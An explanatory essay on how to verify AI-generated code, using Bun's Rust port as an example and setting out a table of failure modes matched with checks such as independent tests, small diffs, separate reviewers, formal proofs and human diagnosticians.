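Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and his count covers only the faults that people have found. But the new version is in wide use. Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, along with the names of 563 Rust files.

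The port is good evidence that people can trust a huge amount of generated code when they have a strong independent check, but most projects don't have one. In a port, the old program defines the right answer for almost any input, while a new program may have only a short description and a few tests. A complete rewrite would also be a poor way to fix an ordinary bug because it puts so much working code at risk.

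### Choosing a check for the likely failure

No single check covers every kind of mistake, so it helps to start with what might be wrong.

| Possible failure | Suitable check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread the requirement | Tests by someone who hasn't seen the code | Cases that nobody specified |
| A fix breaks working code | A small diff (the list of changed lines) | Side effects of the lines that did change |
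| A reported fault may not be real | Running the original program on the suspicious input | Faults on inputs that nobody tries |
| The author overlooked a flaw | A separate reviewer that sees only the change | Mistakes that the author and reviewer share |
| A rare input breaks an important rule | Formal proof | Anything outside the proven rule |
| The system fails in an unfamiliar way | A person able to diagnose it | Parts that the person has never studied |

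Independent tests are easiest to create before the model starts writing. A developer who writes down that bookings of 9–11 and 11–12 don't clash has an expected answer that the model's misunderstanding can't change. For scientific code, Hamdi and colleagues recommend known solutions and physical laws as further sources of expected answers. The tests have to run on the exact version people will use, because after a late edit the earlier results may no longer apply.

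A model doesn't need elaborate tools to run a program. Daxerer and colleagues found that, on short programs, pushing models to use a debugger added little once they could run scripts.

A formal proof is a computer-checked argument that a program obeys a stated rule for every possible input. It can catch faults that random testing would almost never find, such as a multiplication that overflows only for one huge number. Rust's compiler gives a limited guarantee of this kind, because it rejects many memory mistakes before a program can run. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't guarantee this. A proof also doesn't show that the rule itself is right. If someone wrongly states that bookings clash when one starts at the moment the other ends, the faulty booking function can be proved to obey that rule.

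A person who can diagnose the system is the hardest safeguard to replace when a failure involves several components and the bug report describes only a symptom. That person can notice that the rule is wrong or that all the tests share an assumption. A team can check whether it still has such a person by using the method of Oertel and colleagues. It can plant a few faults in a copy of its software, ask the people responsible to find them without AI, and count how many they miss.
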